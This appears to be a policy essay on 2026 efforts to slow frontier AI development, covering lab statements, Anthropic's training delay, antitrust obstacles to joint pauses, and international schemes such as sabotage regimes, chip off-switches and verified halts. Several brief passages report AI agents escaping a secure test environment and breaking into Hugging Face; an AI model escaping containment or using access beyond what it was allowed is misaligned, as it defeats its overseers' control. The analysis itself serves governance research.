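On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, if that ever became necessary. Willison puts the eventual number of signatories at 1,324, and they included Amodei, Zhao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being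 Able to Pace*.

The letter was a weak signal of what the companies would do, because nobody who signed it promised to slow down. A company that intended to race could have let its employees sign, and Zuckerberg attacked his rivals on the day his own chief scientist signed it. The letter was still useful in an assurance game, because each laboratory learned that senior people at the others shared its worry.

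On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to help govern the pace, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably, within nine hours according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

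David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He was right that the endorsements required little of the companies. But a company in an assurance game might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so its failure to act alone doesn't prove that it was bluffing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious, but because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead.

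One part of Amodei's plan demanded more of Anthropic, which committed unilaterally to giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees. This is a costly signal, like a government's decision to admit foreign inspectors. OpenAI also made a sacrifice in September, when it paused training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carries the headline about that pause. The pause is weaker evidence of restraint than one without an accident would be, since any company might stop to repair a fault.

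On 30 November Amodei announced such a pause. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety work, including some of the most senior people who had been making the models more capable. If rivals are only a few months behind, six weeks is a large part of the lead. No other signal that year required as large a sacrifice, though outsiders need the evaluators to confirm that the model would otherwise have been ready to train.

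Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company's shares were up about 8 percent that morning. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise does not support the idea that a short delay would lower a company's share price.

The announcement also included a promise that requires a much smaller sacrifice. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Older models can continue that research in the meantime, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over them. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than two and a half days.

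Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude, over which 14-day waits would add up to 84 days and the longer waits to between 360 and 540. Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. The present wait is short enough that a company intending to race could easily imitate it.

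Competitors showed little sign of following. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress a day before Amodei's essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column published on 2 December, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits, but a company gives up less by asking for limits than by accepting them alone.

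### Who would gain from the rules?

In his November essay, Amodei also asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also slow AI self-improvement through waiting periods and other limits. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself.

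The charge is stronger against some rules than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's objection to a draft bill that classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in 15 days, so he had reason to fear that the bill would soon cover start-ups. A waiting period, by contrast, mainly restrains whichever company has the best model.

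A law can protect the public while also benefiting the company that lobbied for it, so a charge of regulatory capture does not settle whether the law is needed. But the possibility of capture makes lobbying for regulation a weaker signal of restraint, because a company that wanted to race could support rules that burdened its smaller rivals more than itself.

### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

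Governments can sign a treaty to limit their weapons without fear that their citizens will sue them, but American companies that agree to hold back a product may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they generally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever its purpose. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way. Citing safety might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

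The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how binding the arrangement is. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, which would then pause similar work. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the risk would be low. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be riskier, and a formal agreement riskier still. A plaintiff trying to prove an illegal agreement would use the same commitments, checks and penalties that would make companies trust a pause.

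On 18 September, six days after the laboratory heads endorsed a slowdown and before any formal agreement, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cited the July letter. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they also quoted Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit made the September statements riskier than they had seemed, but honest companies and bluffers face the same risk, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

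Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Felstead opposes a general exemption and thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Until such a law exists, the safest course for a company is to slow down alone, in public, and hope that others do the same, because American courts don't treat matching behaviour by itself as proof of an agreement.

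### Companies in a crisis between states

Companies own the data centres and networks that a foreign saboteur would attack, and they largely decide how well to protect them. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems this autumn, and the training delay helped to free staff for the work. Many of the issues were probably minor, but the number suggests that a company in a hurry may leave a lot of security work undone. A company also has no reason to spend enough to prevent a war, because it would bear only a small part of the harm. If attacked, it can't lawfully hack back, so its government has to choose between retaliating and appearing weak.

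After an AI break-in like those of 2026, the first evidence is likely to be in a company's records. The company's lawyers may want it to say little while they work out who might sue, but a foreign government would need an explanation within hours. A company can also speak sooner than its government would like. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Governments often treat the choice to make such an accusation public as a diplomatic decision.

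Announcements of progress can alarm a rival too. In April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, and officials in Beijing may well have been just as worried. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

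Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so a foreign government has more reason to believe a share prospectus than a speech. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is close to the red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a technical document from the day before, the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing was about expected progress, but a Chinese analyst who saw only the filing could easily have thought that the dangerous model already existed.

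Calls for restraint might not reassure that analyst. In the same essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and repeated his support for export controls. An American competitor could take the six-week delay as an invitation to slow down too. In Beijing, it could look like a pause that Anthropic could risk because the controls were holding China back.

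## Which arrangements could make the competition more stable?

A six-week delay at one company does little to reassure governments that fear each other's lead in AI. Analysts have proposed larger arrangements, such as keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage or building superintelligence jointly. A good arrangement would make governments less afraid that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and would ensure they learned in time if a rival were close to gaining one. It would also leave little to gain from striking first and keep working if someone cheated. These aims often conflict. For example, a government that protects its data centres from attack also makes it harder for anyone to stop a dangerous project inside them.

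### Would a faster race be safer?

Any arrangement affects how soon AGI arrives, and experts disagree about whether sooner is better. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps favours a faster, more open race because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once built, AGI might help prevent crises by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

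Her argument depends on how much hurrying raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose the uncertain period lasts ten years and the risk is 3 percent a year, or about 26 percent in total. Shortening the period to five years would reduce the total to about 14 percent. But if hurrying doubled the yearly risk to 6 percent, the total over those five years would be about 27 percent.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage gives evidence that rushing adds danger. Around 2023 AI companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. He admits that companies had become better at testing. But if that fully explained the shorter schedules, they would also have been fixing more of the known faults before release, and he doesn't think they were.

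*Against racing to AGI* explains why safety research doesn't automatically keep up with a race. Tests can show that a model is about to become too capable for its developers to control, but the warning is useful only if the developers can stop. And if new generations of models arrive twice as often, researchers have half as long to study each one.

The paper also scores the choices facing two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a country's choice doesn't affect its rival's, racing never leaves it worse off than holding back, and leaves it better off when the rival races. The case for restraint therefore relies on the paper's further claims that cooperation has extra benefits and that a country can influence what its rival does. For example, if the rival is 60 percent likely to hold back when the country does, but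 only 20 percent likely when it races, restraint is worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.4.

Kreps and Brundage both want rivals to see more of each other's work. Kreps assumes that outsiders can observe test results and the scale of training, though she concedes that a country that opened up alone might be at a disadvantage. So far the evidence favours Brundage, because AI progress sped up in 2026 while companies kept the most informative evidence about it to themselves. Kreps's argument is still a good warning against any slowdown that leads developers to hide their work.

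### Keeping projects open to sabotage

MAIM works only while rivals can sabotage each other's projects, so governments would have to preserve that ability as companies improved their security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that stability depends on how well rivals can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long each country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level (its breakout time).

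Suppose a country could complete a breakout in two months, but its rivals would need three months to notice it and decide what to do. The country could reassure them by dismantling half its chips, which would lengthen the breakout to about four months. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a year later the same breakout would take only about six weeks, and the country would have to give up still more chips.

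Barnett and Scher find precedents in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships, and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. They suggest that governments might ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Security would need to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage it. Attackers might also run out of ways to sabotage a rival, because the victim can repair the weakness that let them in.

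Building data centres far from cities, as Delaney suggests, would make a rival's threat to attack them more believable. Karl Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. A government that built far from cities would therefore give up some protection, and would presumably want its rival to do the same. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, since its AI industry is large and privately owned, with many duplicate facilities.

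A joint off-switch would let rivals stop a project without missiles. For example, chips might be built to shut down on a coded command. The hard part is deciding who may give the command. If both governments have to agree, the one that is cheating will refuse. If either can act alone, mistakes become more common. Suppose each government has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. There is then about a 10 percent chance each year that at least one of them shuts down a project that broke no rules. A government could also threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and hackers might gain control of it.

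Keeping a sabotage regime in place does little to remove the temptation to strike first, because the regime relies on strikes. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under such a regime and low under the worldwide halt they prefer. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race itself. That reply is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less persuasive against proposals that would reduce the temptation to strike. Barnett and Scher add that even two countries that had credibly given up trying to dominate each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

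### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He doesn't expect either side to trust the promise alone, so he also proposes better intelligence about foreign AI projects, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large effort to make society harder to damage. That effort would include stronger cybersecurity, plans for running essential services after an attack, and dispersed or hidden AI facilities. Each country would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

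All this rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and reach some fields long before others. Because new discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories, he expects no single moment to give one country control over the rest. The main danger would be a series of smaller emergencies, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes its developers. Bombing a rival's data centres would solve few of them. He wrote in February 2026 that the first of these emergencies might come within months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

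But progress might not stay gradual. If automated research suddenly accelerated in one country, the other would face the danger that Mazarr considers unlikely, and would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change everything, and that leaders might act because they wrongly believe such a threshold exists. He argues that resilience would still absorb some of the shock. That seems right for cyberattacks and damaged infrastructure, but much less so if one country actually gained a decisive advantage.

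The plan also has some internal tension, because two countries that are each trying not to fall behind can look just like two countries that are racing. If each wants to be three months ahead as a precaution, at least one of them will always be dissatisfied. Inspections or shared measurements might show both that they were roughly level, but Mazarr relies mainly on intelligence gathering, which is better at finding data centres than at measuring what happens inside them.

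### Surviving second place

Frelinger and Mueller instead ask how the United States could avoid disaster whoever is ahead. The name of their strategy, AGI Rideout, recalls the Cold War idea of riding out a nuclear attack with enough weapons left to retaliate. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons changed. They don't aim to win the race or to slow it down.

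In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a government that stood to lose 100 from a rival's decisive advantage would attack if the chance of that advantage was above 26 percent. If its preparations cut the possible loss to 50, it would attack only if the chance was above 52 percent, so it could tolerate much more uncertainty about its rival. The preparations also don't depend on the rival's promises, so cheating by the rival hardly affects them.

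However, nobody knows exactly which weapons to prepare for. The defender has to pay for most of its protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Some protection, such as backup power for hospitals, threatens nobody, but a system for finding enemy submarines could frighten a rival because it might threaten the rival's nuclear deterrent. The best support for Rideout is James Fearon's argument that a country with nuclear weapons has many ways to keep them safe and usable. That argument is much less helpful if a rival loses control of its own AI, since the resulting system might not fear retaliation.

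*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives another reason why second place might be bearable. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so the long-run winner would be the country that gains most after subtracting the damage. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents. Its rival starts two years later, also earns 100 a year, and loses only 20. Eight years after the leader starts, both have gained 480, and from then on the rival is ahead. This would reassure a government that expects ordinary competition, but it assumes that the leader doesn't use its first two years to make catching up impossible.

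IFP also recommends investing in resilience, but it would combine this with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. A longer lead could reduce the risk of an accident by giving American developers more time to be careful, but it could also increase the risk of an attack by giving China more reason to fear that it could never catch up.

### Stopping together

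Researchers at MIRI want governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

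DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could reach the limit in about a day and a half. With 16 chips, it would take about two and a half years, but reaching the lower threshold would take only about nine days, so small groups could still do some unapproved training. People could keep using today's AI, but the coalition would also restrict research that made AI more capable with the same chips.

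If every country complied, none would have to fear a rival's breakthrough, and inspectors would give more warning than spies can. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that governments are not yet willing to sign. They reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry, and that governments could introduce the agreement in stages.

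Barnett and Scher suggest a first stage in which governments would build the means to halt AI development, such as chip tracking and monitoring, without yet agreeing to use them. This would require less commitment from sceptics than agreeing to a halt. Preparation matters because a halt that would be possible now might not be possible in a few years, as chips spread and algorithms improve.

It may already be late for the original plan. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, and in November 2025 they judged that their agreement would be sufficient if implemented then. AI has since taken over part of that research, and limiting new training runs would not stop existing models from continuing it. Barnett and Scher consider whether countries might have to delete such models and return to weaker ones, but they concede that verifying this looks difficult.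 Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A halt also changes the rewards for cheating. A secret project in a race has to overtake rivals that are still advancing, but during a halt even a slow project could eventually pass them because they have stopped. The longer the halt lasted, the more its members would have to rely on catching cheats.

### Building it together

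Governments could also make the race pointless by developing advanced AI jointly. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues for a shared programme under international oversight, because countries will probably recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight. If that's true, a country that waits for a rival to cross a red line will respond too late, so it will be tempted to attack early. Partners in the same project would have less reason to attack it.

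The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) is a more elaborate plan that combines joint development with MAIM. Member states would put most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored facilities, run by a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The plan is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. The organisation would develop safe AI and share it with its members. Members would later regain control of more of the chips for approved purposes.

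If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, and then to computing power. Perhaps 30 percent of the members, acting together, could also activate a remote off-switch. As a last resort, a country could fire missiles at the facilities, which would be far from any city. These powers are meant to restrain the organisation as well as its members, in case somebody seized control of it.

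With 20 members, six votes would be enough to shut down the facilities. The plan sets the threshold low so that no group of countries can shield a dangerous project. But American allies could easily gather six votes against a use of AI that favoured China, and China and its partners might do the same in return. In a crisis, either group could stop the world's main AI supply. A higher threshold would reduce this danger but make it easier to protect a country that cheats.

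The European precedent also fits the United States and China poorly, because its members had reasons to cooperate that those two countries lack. West Germany had recently lost a war and wanted to regain its place in Europe, and the members shared an American ally. Smaller kinds of sharing are more realistic for the United States and China than pooling their most valuable technology. Mueller lists technology exchange between American and Chinese companies as one possible way to reassure a rival, but warns that sharing may reduce suspicion while making the rival better able to attack.

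### How the proposals compare

| Arrangement | Fear of a decisive lead | Warning | Gain from striking first | If somebody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained sabotage regime | Lower while projects stay exposed | Good if rivals accept spying or inspection | High | Rivals must attack quickly |
| Mazarr's restraint and resilience | Lower if progress is gradual | Depends on each country's own intelligence | Low if facilities are dispersed | Defences still help |
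| AGI Rideout | Lower if defences keep up | Less essential | Low | Little changes |
| Verified halt | Low while it lasts | Best, if inspectors have access | Low until a breakout | The coalition must find and stop the project |
| Shared development | Low among members | Good inside, poor outside | Low unless a member tries to seize the project | Members can cut off computing power |

Mazarr's plan and Rideout have the great advantage that a country can start on them alone. The more ambitious arrangements would do more to reduce the underlying fear, but they need cooperation between governments that are afraid of each other. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise looks for a security architecture stable enough among competitors to make other progress possible.

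Governments will probably combine several approaches, but some conflict. A country can't make its data centres as safe as possible to deter an attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mueller recommends starting with measures that conflict with little else, such as getting better at tracing covert attacks. He also recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. Under every proposal, it would be useful to protect power grids and hospitals, and to develop the means to verify limits before agreeing to them.

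### Who decides that a country has cheated?

Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, which reflects their power. Requiring both to agree would deadlock the council when one accused the other, but without that requirement either could accuse the other at will. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a process for settling disputes so that members take fewer unnecessary "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to keep checking compliance themselves.

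The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included an unusual rule to prevent a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If any other party complained that Iran had broken its promises, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which showed that the rule could get around a veto but could not make other countries cooperate.

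Brundage argues that rules are more credible when there is a range of possible responses, each with a clear trigger. A simplified version might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are missing from a declared site | Questions and an inspection within days | The country may have moved them already |
| The country refuses an inspection | No new chips, and limits on finance and travel | It can still use the chips it has |
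| Inspectors confirm a prohibited training run | Remote shutdown and a full trade embargo | The off-switch may not work |
| A secret project is close to superintelligence | Sabotage or military attack | It could start a war |

If a country could break out in four months, sanctions that took a year to hurt would only punish it afterward. The early steps of gradual pressure would therefore need to work quickly, or members would have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

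Rewards could make the early steps more effective. Brundage wants compliant countries to get early access to commercial AI and new chips, and Mueller observes that rewards work best when they last only as long as a country behaves well. A country that already depended on shared AI services would feel their loss at once, but it might doubt a threat of future sanctions.

### Does forceful enforcement bring the danger back?

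*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) includes the destruction of infrastructure among the possible penalties for breaking a treaty. To the target, this could look much like the sabotage that MAIM threatens. Brundage sees a critical distinction, because enforcement responds to the violation of a well-defined standard, while a pre-emptive strike happens partly because there is no such standard.

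That distinction makes a mistaken attack less likely. Under an agreement, a country would know what it had to avoid and could invite inspectors to clear up a false alarm, and several governments would have to be convinced that it was cheating before an attack. But after a launch, the legal justification would do little to calm the country under attack. If the country cheating were the United States or China, the coalition would face the same risk of nuclear war as a rival acting alone.

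Force is a more credible way to stop smaller states than to stop either superpower. A halt would last only if both superpowers kept believing they were safer taking part in it. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours cooperation, acknowledges that enforcement would have to be very strong and that there are few concrete proposals for it.

Abecassis compares the MIRI plan to a defensive military coalition, and points out that former enemies have formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat. The comparison works if leaders see superintelligence as that kind of threat. But the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down soon after Germany and Japan surrendered. A coalition against superintelligence might have to last for decades. If it succeeded, the danger would never become visible, and some members might conclude that it had never existed.

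### Russia, American allies and everyone else

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company a chance to catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Other countries therefore have to join or lack the means to continue. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect projects elsewhere. Its draft would deny outsiders any chips or factories that could enable unsupervised development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

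Russia is the hardest case, because it has no leading AI project to bargain with but has enough nuclear weapons to disrupt a deal between other countries. An agreement that reassured the United States and China about each other could leave Russia afraid of both. American defences built against China might also work against Russian missiles. In the worst case that MSADS considers, Russian leaders who feared permanent American dominance would try to force concessions by firing conventional missiles at AI facilities, and then a few nuclear ones. Such an attack would be extremely reckless, but Russia would have more reason to consider it if nobody had offered it protection.

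Membership could give Russia something to lose. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council add states with significant power or particular influence over AI. A seat would give Russia access to inspection reports and a say in how the coalition used force. Russia could also use the seat to obstruct the council's work, so the founders might offer it the reports but not a veto.

American allies have more influence than their own AI companies would give them, because neither a halt nor a joint project could control the supply of chips without the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Mueller thinks even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Beijing believed the allies would restrain Washington.

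The allies could also build a joint project. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China pool their money, data and researchers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in countries other than those two. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people such as a French researcher who has settled in California. The *Blueprint* also predicts that keeping up would require much more investment. A third leading project would make its members less dependent on American companies, but everyone would have to monitor another project, which would add to the risk of an accident.

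MSADS proposes that European countries start a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. They would announce in advance, in somewhat ambiguous terms, what kind of AI development might make them intervene, and use the announcement to press others to join. The announcement might influence public opinion, but it is hard to take seriously as a military threat against the United States, since most of those countries rely on the American alliance for their own defence.

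A government that wanted to damage an American AI company might prefer to attack its data centres in a smaller country, because that would be less likely to start a war with the United States. Iran has already hit American-owned data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. If only the United States and China negotiated a sabotage regime, the countries that host these data centres could be attacked first, without having had any say in where the red lines were.
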